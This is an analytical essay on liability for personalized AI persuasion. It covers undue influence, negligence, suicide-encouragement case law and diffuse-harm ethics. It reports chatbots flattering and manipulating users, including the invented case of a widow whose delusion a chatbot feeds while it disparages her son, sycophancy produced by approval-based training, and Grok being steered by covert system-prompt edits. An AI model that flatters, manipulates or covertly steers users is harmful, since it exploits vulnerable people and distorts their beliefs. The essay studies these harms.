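# Personalized AI persuasion at scale, and who is responsible when its harm falls on one person or on many

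## One-to-one, group and mass influence: the terms and the dispute

Personalized AI persuasion is the use of language models to change what people believe or do through messages tailored to each person. A language model is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and writes replies. A chatbot is a language model that a company offers for conversation. In 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that its models reach more than one billion active users, according to CTV News. People ask chatbots about politics, health, money and personal problems, and the answers can change their minds. Researchers, courts and regulators disagree about who is responsible when such a change causes harm.

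A cult recruiter works on a few people at a time, learning what each of them lacks and adjusting the approach to fit, while a broadcaster sends one message to millions. *Slopaganda* (2025) follows mass propaganda from the printing press to the cheap radio sets that Joseph Goebbels commissioned to bring Nazi broadcasts into German homes, and argues that generative AI adds mass personalization to it. Tailoring means fitting a message to what the sender knows about the recipient, and it is called microtargeting when a campaign does it to many people. A chatbot combines something like the recruiter's private conversation with a reach greater than the broadcaster's. Much of the dispute is about whether it can influence people as strongly as either.

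### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Persuasion is any deliberate attempt to change a person's beliefs or behaviour by communication. Rational persuasion uses relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and it succeeds only if the listener still finds the evidence convincing after scrutinising it. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning. Deception, or deliberately causing a false belief, is a form of manipulation. Coercion removes a person's options, typically with a threat they cannot reasonably resist.

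El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, draw roughly these distinctions, but concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client's body. Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts the main theories by whether they treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. A theory that requires hidden influence accounts well for subliminal cues but leaves out nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure, which the target usually notices. This matters for chatbots because a user can read every word of a chatbot's flattery and still give it too much weight.

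Coercive persuasion, the term for what people fear from cults, means changing beliefs by controlling a person's surroundings, contacts and information over time, often under pressure not to leave. The law has a neighbouring idea, undue influence: a decision does not bind, or gives a claim, when another person overpowered the will of the one who made it. Quinn and Heisler (2019), in *Undue Influence*, describe a 2010 study which found that legal and social-services writing on the two ideas shared the same features: a vulnerable victim, an influencer with power, certain tactics and an unfair result. California wrote a similar list into law from 2014. Under the California Welfare and Institutions Code's *Section 15610.70*, undue influence is "excessive persuasion" that overcomes a person's free will and results in inequity. A court must consider the following:

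- how vulnerable the victim was, for instance through illness, loneliness, distress or dependence on others, and whether the influencer was aware of this or ought to have been;
- the influencer's apparent authority, for example as a relative, a spiritual adviser or an expert;
- the tactics, among them affection, intimidation, and control over the victim's contacts, information, medication or sleep;
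- the fairness of the result, including how far it departs from what the victim previously intended.

A chatbot matches parts of this list closely, because it can offer affection and an air of expertise to an isolated person, but other parts do not apply at all, because it cannot keep anyone awake or physically stop them from leaving.

### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish process harm from outcome harm in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study. Process harm occurs whenever someone tries to manipulate another person, even if the attempt fails, because the attempt itself disregards the target's capacity to deliberate. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt changes what the target believes or does, and the change is bad for them.

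Process harm and outcome harm can each occur without the other. A doctor who intimidates a patient into taking a drug the patient needs does process harm but no outcome harm in the ordinary sense. El-Sayed and colleagues give an example of outcome harm without process harm, in which good arguments persuade someone to give a child a nutritious meal, and that person has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to it. The DeepMind team therefore measured the two separately. They counted manipulative cues in the model's messages to measure process, and measured changes in participants' beliefs and behaviour for outcome. Messages with more manipulative cues did not reliably produce larger changes.

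Whether a rule targets process or outcome determines when it can apply. A rule about process can apply to a company before anyone is hurt, because testers can look for manipulative behaviour in an unreleased model. A rule about outcome applies only once an injury has happened or can be shown to be likely. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act takes this second approach, prohibiting manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. California's definition of undue influence requires both process and outcome, so an unfair result alone is not enough to prove it.

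### A cult, a broadcaster and a chatbot

El-Sayed and colleagues give three reasons for treating chatbot persuasion as a new kind of risk: the system can adjust its approach to each reply in real time, a long exchange allows changes too small to notice individually, and there are too many conversations for people to review. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, adds that a chatbot's answer depends on what the user has disclosed and what the system infers from it, in a process the user cannot observe.

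| | Cult | Broadcaster | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many people it reaches | A handful to some thousands | Up to many millions at once | More than a billion, counting OpenAI's users alone |
| Tailored message | Yes, by people who know the recruit | Hardly; one message for an audience or a segment of it | Yes, from what the user discloses and the system infers |
| Adapts to replies | Yes | No | Yes, from one message to the next |
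| Pressure from other people | Strong and constant | Weak; viewers may talk it over | None in the conversation itself |
| Outsiders can see it | Rarely | Yes | Rarely |
| Record | Mostly the memories of members | Recordings and archives | Usually a full transcript, which few people ever read |
| Someone intends the result | Usually the leaders | Usually an owner, editor or sponsor | Sometimes; training can also produce it without a plan |

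A chatbot resembles a cult least in social pressure, because it has no group of members and the user loses no friends by closing the window. But it does appear to give personal attention. Communication researchers call messages "masspersonal" when they reach people through mass channels yet carry signs of being "for you and about you". *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) applies the idea to flattering chatbots, whose praise can seem to respond to one user's experience.

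Chatbot conversations are less visible to the public than broadcasts. *Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025) observes that anyone can in principle discuss an advertisement, a television show or a book, while a private exchange with an AI system is hard to open to that kind of discussion. Two recent studies of political slant show how much more effort it takes to examine private exchanges. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) examines an online encyclopedia written by a language model, which had about 885,000 articles at its launch in October 2025. Because the articles are public, a researcher can compare a sentence with its Wikipedia counterpart and see that only one of them introduces the governor of Ohio as "a longstanding pro-life advocate". A single private conversation can't show a user whether a chatbot answers other people differently, so Timoneda had to stage 7,500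 conversations in which scripted users differed only in their politics. On abortion, OpenAI's system mirrored every user's position, Google's took no position with any user, and Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, accommodated only conservatives.

A former cult member usually has to reconstruct years of talk from memory, but a chatbot user can often produce a full transcript. So the evidence about any one person may be unusually good, while the company keeps the evidence about the population.

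### Who, if anyone, intends the influence

An outsider may use a model to persuade. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, showed that small models on ordinary hardware can play political characters coherently and produce influence content without human involvement. When these characters had to answer counter-arguments, they held to their ideology more strongly and their content grew more extreme. Responsibility here falls first on the person running the campaign, as it would with a printing press. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that AI companies' own investigations of such operations found little sign that people widely shared the material. It also notes that many companies are starting to place sponsored content in chats. In that case the outsider pays and the company delivers the content, so both know what is going on.

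A company can also steer its own model. In a clear example from May 2025, Grok began replying to users of X, Musk's social network, with remarks about a "white genocide" in South Africa. Newsday (2025) reported that the users had asked about baseball, video games or the renaming of a streaming service. The computer scientist Jen Golbeck posted a photograph from a dog show, asked whether it was true, and got an answer about attacks on white farmers. Because the replies made nearly identical points each time, Golbeck concluded that someone had written the answer in by hand and mistakenly made it appear far too often. Musk had expressed the same views on his own account.

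Nearly two days after the change, xAI blamed an employee's "unauthorized modification", which had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before every conversation, and to stop staff from changing it without review. In February, an employee had already told Grok to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), a co-founder said that the employee had not asked anyone at the company for confirmation. In July, after another change of instructions, Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that language models do not "precisely understand their system prompts";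 a company can therefore change a model's instructions deliberately and still get a result it did not want.

The May episode was a clumsy attempt at stealth persuasion, which slips arguments into conversations about other things. In overt persuasion, the conversation is openly about the disputed topic. The public noticed the attempt because the replies were public and absurd. The episode shows that one employee can change overnight what a chatbot tells a very large audience, but it doesn't show that anyone came to believe the claim.

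Finally, the influence may be an unintended result of training a model to please. In the usual procedure, as Timoneda describes it, the chatbot writes several answers to the same prompt, people rank them, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and the developer adjusts the chatbot until the second model scores its answers highly. Raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so this training produces sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and validate whatever its user says. In long conversations, sycophancy can contribute to a delusional spiral, in which the user grows steadily more certain of a false belief that the chatbot keeps confirming.

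The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several answers to whether influence counts as manipulation when nobody intended it. One is that manipulation doesn't require intent. Another is that it does, so a machine cannot manipulate. A middle position blames the designer for taking too little care to prevent manipulative behaviour. Cardiff University's *The Rise of Digital Manipulation* (2024) similarly says that harmful influence can be "unintentional but not accidental". The middle position seems the most useful for assigning responsibility because it takes into account what the developer knew. Researchers had described sycophancy in print by 2023, so a developer who trains a model on approval today can hardly claim to be surprised by the result.

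Outsiders often cannot tell deliberate steering from accident. Timoneda found that Grok 3 accommodated both liberal and conservative users on abortion, while the later Grok 4.3 accommodated conservatives but not liberals. The cause could be an instruction, a choice of training data or a side effect of something else, and only xAI can know which.

### Two shapes of harm

Individual harm is injury to an identifiable person that someone can in principle trace to an identifiable act or product. If a chatbot has a billion users and badly hurts one in a thousand, the million injuries are all individual harms, because each victim can be named and there is probably a transcript of their conversation with the chatbot.

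Now suppose that the chatbot hurts nobody badly but moves everyone by one point, raising support for some policy among its users from 50 to 51 percent. If nobody moved the other way, ten million people have changed sides, enough to decide a close vote. About one in fifty of the 510 million supporters holds that view because of the chatbot, but nothing distinguishes them from the rest. This is diffuse harm, which consists of small or unlikely effects on very many people, so no one can confidently identify a victim. A one-point shift is realistic. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) estimated a shift of about that size on a policy question, with a margin of error that included zero.

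Harm to one person and harm spread across many are less distinct than they seem, because a severe injury to a known person can be nearly as hard to attribute as a changed vote. Lawyers distinguish general causation (whether a product can cause a kind of injury at all) from specific causation (whether it caused a particular person's injury). If three users in a thousand would have broken down anyway and four now do, statistics can show that the chatbot causes breakdowns, but the chance that it caused any one victim's breakdown is only one in four, unless the transcript provides more evidence.

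People who accept these definitions still disagree about who should be responsible for the harm. Some say a chatbot that injures someone is a defective product or a careless service like any other, and its maker should be liable to the injured person under existing law. Others say most of the harm is spread too thinly for any victim to sue over, so companies must owe duties to the public as a whole. Sceptics think the danger is overstated. They argue that chatbots seldom change minds in ordinary use and that adults are responsible for what they choose to believe.

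## The view that existing law on injury to one person fits

Those who think existing law is enough point out that a chatbot talks to one person at a time, that the exchange usually survives in writing, and that an identifiable company built the chatbot. A lawyer with the transcript can read each of the user's messages alongside the reply, with dates, and trace how the user's beliefs changed. By comparison, a former cult member has mostly memories to set against the leaders' denials, and a recording of a broadcast shows nothing about any one listener.

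A transcript also lets an expert test the model in a way that nobody could test a human witness. If the company has kept the version that the user talked to, the expert can run the same conversation through it a thousand times, count how often the harmful reply comes back, and repeat the test on a version with a safeguard added. The results would be good evidence about whether the company could have built something safer. They would be weaker evidence about what caused the injury, because they can't show how the user would have reacted to a different reply.

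Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, argues that courts need no new category of law when AI persuasion injures one person. Before a machine-learning system is trained, a person chooses its training goal. Other people then choose the data, the product, the standing instructions, the safeguards and how to respond to complaints. Nobody chose the particular sentence that hurt the user, but Hilbert uses the example of a die to argue that the company can still be responsible. The maker of a fair die does not choose which face will land upwards, but does choose the faces and their weighting. If rolling the same number five times in a row would injure someone, the maker could have known that this would occasionally happen. Hilbert treats a language model as, in effect, a die with an enormous number of faces, so the company's responsibility depends on whether it could foresee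 the kind of harm.

Hilbert calls all of these decisions "intention", which seems too broad a use of the word. A developer who trains a model to predict the next word intends almost nothing about any particular user. But the legal argument still works, because it depends on whether the harm was foreseeable, and most claims for accidental injury have never required intent.

### Undue influence, tried on an invented case

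Suppose that Ruth, a seventy-one-year-old widow in Sacramento, starts using a chatbot to make sense of the notebooks left by her late husband, an engineer. In the first week she tells it that she is lonely and sleeps badly. By the second month it is telling her that the notebooks describe a new kind of battery, that she understands them remarkably well, and that she should file for a patent before somebody else does. When her son calls this nonsense, the chatbot replies that families often fail to recognise a discovery. Over six months she pays the company $120 in subscriptions and spends $60,000, which she had meant for her grandchildren, on a patent agent and a workshop for a battery that does not work. She stops taking her son's calls and eventually is in a psychiatric hospital for three weeks.

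A judge must consider all four factors in California's definition of undue influence but, as Quinn and Heisler note, can find undue influence even if not all of them are present.

Ruth's vulnerability is easy to show, because she had written to the system about her grief and loneliness. No employee read her messages, but the *California Code, Welfare and Institutions Code* also counts what the influencer should have known. A company whose system stores such disclosures and uses them to shape its replies cannot easily claim ignorance.

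Apparent authority is a less clear fit. The chatbot wrote like an expert, but it held no position, and the screen probably carried a notice that it can make mistakes. A court would have to decide whether a confident manner is enough to count as apparent authority.

The chatbot used several of the listed tactics, including affection. Haste in changing someone's property rights and claims of expertise in doing so are also listed, and they describe the advice about the patent fairly well. Control is a weaker fit because, although the chatbot disparaged the son's opinion, it could not intercept his calls, and Ruth was free to read about batteries elsewhere.

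The result was plainly bad for Ruth, and it departed from her plans for the money. But the patent agent and the workshop did the work she ordered. In the usual case, a carer or a new friend ends up with the house, and the court returns it to the owner. The bill that added the four factors, *CA AB140*, ties financial abuse to property that "a person or entity" takes, obtains or keeps from an elder or dependent adult. A company is an entity, but this one has only $120 to return, unless a court decides that it helped somebody else take the rest. If Ruth were forty and in good health, the scheme for elders and dependent adults would not cover her.

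The absence of a human influencer is also a difficulty, because a court would have to treat the chatbot's replies as the company's own persuasion. The absence of intent may be less of a problem. Lake County News' *Estate planning financial elder abuse and undue influence* explains that before 2014 a claimant often had to prove that someone abused a confidential relationship "for the purpose of obtaining an unfair advantage". The current definition does not mention that purpose. Nerenberg's *Undoing Undue Influence* (2021) traces the older rule to the Civil Code of 1872. That rule still governs contract disputes, so purpose would matter again if Ruth tried to cancel a contract.

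Undue influence therefore describes what happened to Ruth rather well, but it offers her very little, because its ordinary remedy returns what the influencer gained and does not compensate for harm such as her three weeks in hospital.

### Negligence, design defect and failure to warn

Negligence is carelessness that causes injury, and the claimant need not show that the defendant gained anything. Ruth would have to prove four things:

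- **Duty:** the company owed reasonable care to people whom its product could foreseeably hurt.
- **Breach:** it did less than a reasonable company would have done, for instance by never testing the model in conversations that last for months.
- **Causation:** she would have escaped the harm if the company had taken care, and the harm was of a kind it could foresee.
- **Damage:** she suffered a loss that the law compensates.

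On foreseeability, Hilbert cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.07 percent of its weekly users send messages that show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 900 million weekly users, that is 630,000 people. The estimate does not show that the chatbot made any of them ill, but a company that has published it can hardly claim that it could not foresee a user like Ruth. Damage is a serious obstacle because American courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss in negligence. Her claim may therefore depend more on the hospital stay than on the $60,000.

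A design defect claim concerns the product more than how careful the company was. Under a common American test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product unreasonably dangerous. Hilbert traces manufacturers' liability from a car's wooden wheel in 1916 through an exploding Coca-Cola bottle in 1944 to a circular saw in 1983. Ruth's lawyer would have to describe a better chatbot, perhaps one trained to agree less or one that suggests outside advice before a user spends her savings. The alternative also has to remain useful, so a chatbot that contradicted everybody would not qualify, even though it would never have encouraged Ruth. American courts have only begun to decide whether a chatbot is a product for this purpose.

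A failure-to-warn claim requires a risk that the company knew or should have known about, the lack of an adequate warning, and a likelihood that a proper warning would have prevented the harm. A lonely person who reads "This chatbot can make mistakes" is warned about wrong facts, but not that the system tends to agree with her or that its agreement is poor evidence that she is right. The company would argue that Ruth, who ignored her own son, would not have listened to a notice either. A warning might have helped her in the first week, but probably not by the fourth month.

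All three claims are hard to prove. The company holds the test results and training records, and even with those an expert may be unable to say which design choice led to which reply. Hilbert proposes a rebuttable presumption. If a system causes harm of a foreseeable kind, the court would presume a defect until the company shows that it took care and that no reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. This is sensible, but if claimants need it to win, existing law fits only after a considerable change in who has to prove what. In product liability cases, courts also usually judge a product as it was when it left the manufacturer, whereas a company may change a chatbot several times during a single user's six months with it.

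### Cases in which words were enough

A company might also reply that it produced only words. American courts have upheld convictions based on words alone, though the defendants were people who knew what they were doing.

Michelle Carter was seventeen in July 2014, when her eighteen-year-old boyfriend, Conrad Roy, killed himself. They had rarely met in person and mostly texted and talked by phone. At first she urged him to get professional help. After he refused, she helped him plan his suicide, scolded him for delaying and made him promise to go through with it. On the night he died, he became frightened and got out of the truck where he was attempting suicide, and she told him over the phone to get back in. In *Commonwealth v. Michelle Carter* (2019), the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts upheld her conviction for involuntary manslaughter, although she was elsewhere and had only talked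 and texted with him.

The prosecution had to prove wanton or reckless conduct, not that she wanted him dead. Such conduct is deliberate and carries a high likelihood of substantial harm to another person. A court can base that finding on what the defendant knew or on what an ordinary person would have realised. The judges also rejected her free speech defence because her words were an integral part of a crime. They added that the ruling did not cover general discussion of suicide, or a family's conversations with a dying adult about the end of life.

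*Carter* supports the argument from transcripts. The prosecution had what was apparently the couple's entire text history, but the conviction depended on an instruction given in an unrecorded phone call. The court knew of it chiefly because Carter described it to a friend two months later. If a chatbot had given that instruction, the log would include it.

The ruling on causation is much less helpful to someone like Ruth. The trial judge found that Carter was also reckless in the nearly two weeks before the final evening, but that this earlier conduct did not cause the death. In the judge's account, Roy caused his own actions until he left the truck, and only Carter's order to get back in overpowered his will. Most of what worries people about chatbots is more like those two weeks of texts than like the order.

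William Melchert-Dinkel, of Faribault, Minnesota, answered posts on suicide websites. He posed as a caring young nurse who also meant to die and urged his correspondents to kill themselves. Two of them, Mark Drybrough in England and Nadia Kajouji in Canada, killed themselves. A Minnesota statute made it a crime to intentionally advise, encourage or assist another person's suicide. In March 2014 the state's Supreme Court, in *State of Minnesota v. William Francis Melchert-Dinkel*, struck down the bans on advising and encouraging suicide as violations of free speech but kept the ban on assisting it.

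Minnesota had argued, much as Massachusetts later did, that the constitution does not protect words that are part of a crime. But suicide is not a crime in Minnesota, so the words could only be part of the crime that the statute itself created, and the court called that reasoning circular. Massachusetts avoided this problem by charging manslaughter, which is a crime whatever means a person uses. The Minnesota court also thought that a ban on advice and encouragement would catch people who were only expressing a view. Assistance is narrower because it means giving a person what they need to carry out the suicide, though instructions alone can be enough.

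Justice Page objected in dissent that this reading might make it a crime to publish a book that describes methods of suicide. The majority replied that the statute covers helping "another", not "others", so it applies only to speech aimed at a specific individual. That reply is the best legal reason in these rulings to treat a chatbot differently from a broadcaster. A chatbot composes its answer for one user from what that user has just disclosed, while a book is the same for every reader.

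The Minnesota Court of Appeals then applied the surviving word, "assists", in *State of Minnesota v. William Francis Melchert-Dinkel* (2015). It upheld the conviction for assisting Drybrough, who had received detailed instructions, but reversed the conviction for attempting to assist Kajouji. Melchert-Dinkel had offered her friendship, a promise to die too, and repeated praise for a method that she did not use. The court classed this as advice, encouragement and "general comfort or support". A chatbot that refuses to give instructions but keeps agreeing with a despairing user would probably not count as assisting either, at least in a criminal case.

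An organisation can also commit the offence. A jury convicted the Final Exit Network of assisting a suicide, and the appeals court upheld the verdict in *FEN v State* (2016). But none of these cases involved software whose replies nobody wrote, and anyone who sues a chatbot's maker still has to show that the fault lay in the chatbot's design, testing or supervision. However, someone suing for damages needs to show only that the claim is more likely true than not, while a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

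### A pattern of behaviour as the offence

England and Wales have an offence that does not depend on one decisive moment. Under section 76 of the *Serious Crime Act 2015*, a person commits a crime by "repeatedly or continuously" behaving towards someone in a controlling or coercive way if the two are personally connected, the behaviour has a serious effect, and the offender knows or ought to know that it will. The maximum sentence is five years. According to the Home Office's *Controlling or coercive behaviour statutory guidance*, the offence closed a gap in the law around patterns of behaviour in continuing relationships. Leeds City Council's *Coercive control offence* explains that prosecutors weigh the cumulative impact, so acts that look minor separately can amount to a crime together.

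The offence does not cover chatbots. "Personally connected" means, among other things, that two people are relatives, have agreed to marry or have been in an intimate relationship. A court would be very unlikely to treat a companion chatbot as a partner, even though some users would. A serious effect means fear of violence on at least two occasions, or serious alarm or distress that substantially disrupts daily life, but Ruth was happy for most of her six months.

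The way of reading the evidence could carry over to a civil claim. Six months of compliments to Ruth, each a little further from the truth, might look careless even though no single one would. The Act also judges what someone ought to know by what a reasonable person with the same information would know. That standard would be demanding for a company that stores every message.

### The victim's own choice

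Ruth signed the cheques herself, and an adult who follows foolish advice has still chosen to follow it. Courts have long held that a victim's free and informed choice can break the chain of causation between someone else's earlier conduct and the harm.

The usual answer is that a victim's choice does not break the chain of causation if the risk of that choice is what made the conduct careless. A hospital that fails to watch a suicidal patient cannot defend itself by saying that the patient chose to die, because the watching was meant to prevent that choice. By the same reasoning, a developer that knows its model tends to confirm false beliefs can foresee that some users will act on them. In *Carter* and the Minnesota appeal, the courts treated the victim's decision as something another person can help cause. Melchert-Dinkel argued that Drybrough had already made up his mind, that someone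 else had also sent him instructions, and that he died four days after their last exchange. The Minnesota Court of Appeals found that Drybrough had still been wavering. It agreed with the trial court that the assistance need not be the only cause, and held that the death need not follow at once.

The objection is weaker still when the victim is vulnerable. The Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts stressed that Roy was young, mentally ill and dependent on Carter as his closest confidant, so his decision to get back into the truck was hardly free. In injury cases generally, a person who breaks down more easily than most can still recover damages for the whole breakdown. Courts can also divide the blame. If a jury put Ruth's losses at $200,000 and her own share of the fault at 25 percent, most American states would let her collect $150,000.

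These answers are persuasive when a user has told the chatbot that she is grieving, alone and not sleeping, but much less so when a healthy adult who gives no sign of trouble asks for an opinion on an investment and loses money on it. In the second case the objection seems right, and the loss should probably stay with the person who made the choice.

Even a good claim takes years, as Hilbert concedes, and an injured person has to bring it. The Consilience Project, in an essay on social media, tries to make a case without one. It argues that "large segments of the population" are already under undue influence and asks whether the technologists who built the platforms are culpable. The four factors don't help answer that question, because a judge who applies them looks at one person's weaknesses and compares what that person did with what they had meant to do before. A voter whom a chatbot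 has nudged towards a policy has no medical costs to claim and may be content with the new opinion.

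## The view that the harm is spread over a population and needs another kind of responsibility

A voter whom a chatbot has nudged towards a policy probably doesn't know that it influenced them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* observes that people usually assign blame when one person has harmed another. Supporters of the population view think this habit leads people to overlook most of the damage a chatbot could do. They argue that a company whose chatbot talks with a billion people owes duties to the public as a whole, and can breach them before anyone has identified a victim.

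Sometimes the victim notices the harm but never learns its cause, as when a dose of radiation leads to cancer many years later. In other cases the effect is too slight for anyone to notice. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, considered such slight effects after the Chernobyl nuclear accident and the Bhopal gas leak, and agreed with the philosopher Derek Parfit that they matter morally when they reach many people.

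### Harm that nobody notices

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a thousand torturers with one victim each. Each torturer turns the switch on his victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn makes a difference the victim can feel, but by the end of the day the victim is in severe pain. The torturers then change their method, and each presses one button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer exactly as before, but every torturer can truthfully say that he made nobody's pain noticeably worse.

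Parfit thinks these "Harmless Torturers" act as wrongly as they did before, and offers two explanations. The first is that pain may get worse by an amount too small to notice, so each torturer adds a thousand tiny amounts that sum to as much suffering as he used to inflict on one person. The second is that an act that harms nobody may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. In 1984 he preferred to rely on the second explanation because fewer people would dispute it. He withdrew it in the draft *What We Together Do* (1988), writing that "the mistake was mine".

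Chatbots could produce several versions of this story. Ruth, the invented widow of the previous section, received six months of compliments, each barely stronger than the last, so her case resembles the original torture, in which one torturer turns the switch on one victim again and again. If several chatbots, advertisers and social networks each shift public opinion by an unnoticeable amount, they resemble the Harmless Torturers. A single company that shifts a billion users very slightly, while nobody else does, is closer to Parfit's "Single Torturer", who turns up one morning and presses his button once while the victims are already in pain from natural causes. Parfit was inclined to call the Single Torturer's act wrong but knew many people who disagreed. Opinion differs from pain, however, because officials add up the votes, so a shift that no voter notices can have an effect that everyone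 notices, by changing who governs.

In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) tries to explain what is wrong with such acts without mentioning groups. In his example, a butcher orders a crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 leads a farm to raise and kill 25 more birds. A shopper who doesn't know how many the butcher has sold has a 1 in 25 chance of causing the suffering of 25 chickens, so the expected harm is the suffering of one chicken. More generally, if *n* acts together cause harm *B*, and each is equally likely to trigger it, each act has an expected harm of *B/n*.

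This reasoning is more persuasive when applied to a company than to a shopper. Suppose ten million people vote on a proposal and, without any chatbot, the number in favour is equally likely to fall anywhere between 4.5 and 5.5 million. One extra vote has about a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the result. A company that moves opinion by one percentage point adds 100,000 votes, so it has about a one-in-ten chance of changing the outcome.

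Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences response*, rejects Kagan's solution. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) explains his point that a shopper who knows suppliers keep spare stock may have good reason to think her purchase is far from any trigger. This is a serious difficulty for judging individual shoppers, but the spare stock will not absorb 100,000 purchases.

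The torturers are harder for Kagan because no single button seems to trigger anything, but he argues that one must. He imagines asking a victim "Are you in pain?" at each setting of a machine that runs from 0 to 1,000. The answer is no at 0 and yes at 1,000, so it must change between two neighbouring settings, and he concludes that the victim perceives a difference there. Julia Nefsky rejected this in a reply published the same year. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, summarises her position as the claim that in some cases an act "simply has no chance of making a difference". Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, explains the reasoning. At the crucial setting, the victim may report that it feels just like the last one and also, for the first time, that it hurts. Similarly, someone watching green fade into orange can find every shade identical to the one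 before it and still notice that the colour has changed. Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, partly agrees with each side, arguing that a threshold must exist but that the victim may be unable to feel it.

A later argument does not depend on what the victim can feel. *Against the no-difference argument* (Elga 2023) compares two lotteries. One puts the victim at a random setting from 0 to 999, and the other raises each outcome by one, to a setting from 1 to 1,000. If a single step up never makes anyone worse off, then swapping the lower lottery for the higher one cannot hurt the victim, whatever number comes up. But both lotteries give the same chances of settings 1 to 999, so the swap only replaces a chance of setting 0, which causes no discomfort, with an equal chance of setting 1,000, which causes the most. That is a bad exchange for the victim. So either some single step does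 make the victim worse off, or an act can be wrong even if it was certain to make nobody worse off. The torturers' excuse fails in both cases. This seems to me to settle the narrow question, although it leaves open how much blame each torturer deserves.

Spiekermann also considers a victim who cannot feel an extra volt but could read it off a voltmeter. Similarly, a chatbot user cannot feel her opinion drift by one point, but the company can find out about such an effect by giving two versions of a model to two random groups of users, questioning both groups afterwards and measuring the difference.

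### Small shifts in a large population

The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose made the medical version of this argument in *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations* (1985). He argued that a large number of people at small risk may produce more cases of a disease than a small number at high risk. For example, mothers under thirty each had a very low risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome, but they were so numerous that they had about half of all such babies. Mothers of forty and over, whose risk was much higher, had only 13 percent.

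A small shift across a population can greatly increase the number of people at its extreme. Suppose that people's readiness to accept false beliefs follows a bell curve, and that anyone more than two standard deviations above the average (a standard deviation measures how widely people differ) can no longer manage everyday life. That is 2.3 percent of people. If a chatbot moves everyone up by a tenth of a standard deviation, the share rises to 2.9 percent, or about six million more people among a billion users. A chatbot that drove one user in ten thousand into the same state, and did not affect the rest, would harm 100,000.

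These numbers are invented, and the result depends on the whole curve moving together. If the people closest to the line resist the chatbot, the six million may not exist. Akbulut and colleagues designed their experiments to measure small harms, partly because low-level harm to individuals may amount to large-scale harm to society.

Rose's argument affects which safeguards are worth having. A company that watches for users in crisis and sends them to a helpline protects people who are already at high risk. To lower risk across the whole population, it would have to make the model flatter everyone a little less. Most users would gain nothing noticeable, and some would like the product less. Rose called this the prevention paradox, in which a measure that greatly benefits a population may offer very little to each person it affects.

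### When every claimant probably loses

The six million people in that example have suffered individual harm, and each of them could in principle sue. Their difficulty is that many other people would have broken down anyway. Epidemiologists divide the rate of an illness among people exposed to something by the rate among similar people who were not, and call the result the relative risk, or RR. If the ordinary rate is *r*, the rate among chatbot users is RR × *r*. Of these cases, *r* would have happened without the chatbot, and the rest, RR × *r* − *r*, would not. The chance that the chatbot caused any given case is therefore

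(RR × *r* − *r*) / (RR × *r*) = (RR − 1) / RR.

With a relative risk (RR) of 1.2, about 833 of every 1,000 users who break down would have done so anyway. Each user has a 17 percent chance of being one of the other 167, which falls far short of "more likely than not", so all 1,000 claimants lose. If each breakdown costs the victim $200,000, the company has caused $33 million of damage and pays nothing. A safeguard that prevented half of the extra breakdowns would save users nearly $17 million, but the company would pay for it and save nothing.

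When statistics are the only evidence, claimants start to win once the relative risk (RR) passes 2. If the chatbot triples the risk, there is a 67 percent chance that it caused any given claimant's breakdown, so all 1,000 claimants win, including about 333 who would have broken down anyway. The rule makes a company pay too much for a very dangerous product and nothing for a mildly dangerous one, which could easily do more total harm if many more people use it.

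A defendant or a claimant could attack the calculation's assumptions. It assumes that the chatbot caused the higher rate, but people who are lonely or already unwell may use chatbots more, which could also explain it. It also assumes that the chatbot causes only breakdowns that would never otherwise have happened, and prevents none. If the chatbot brings forward some breakdowns that would have come years later, or protects some users while harming others, it has injured more people than the formula counts. The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins explained this problem in the 1980s.

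Finally, the formula treats every claimant as average. Supporters of ordinary lawsuits would object most strongly to this, because they expect the transcript to show who was harmed. Suppose the transcript shows the chatbot feeding a false belief in 90 percent of the breakdowns it caused and in 10 percent of the others. Then 150 true victims and 83 other people have such a transcript, so anyone in that group has a 64 percent chance of being a true victim, and wins. But the more widely the chatbot flatters its users, the weaker such a transcript is as evidence about any one of them. If it flatters nearly everybody, so that the same kind of transcript turns up in 30 percent of the other cases, then 250 people who would have broken down anyway have one too, the chance falls to 38 percent, and everyone loses again.

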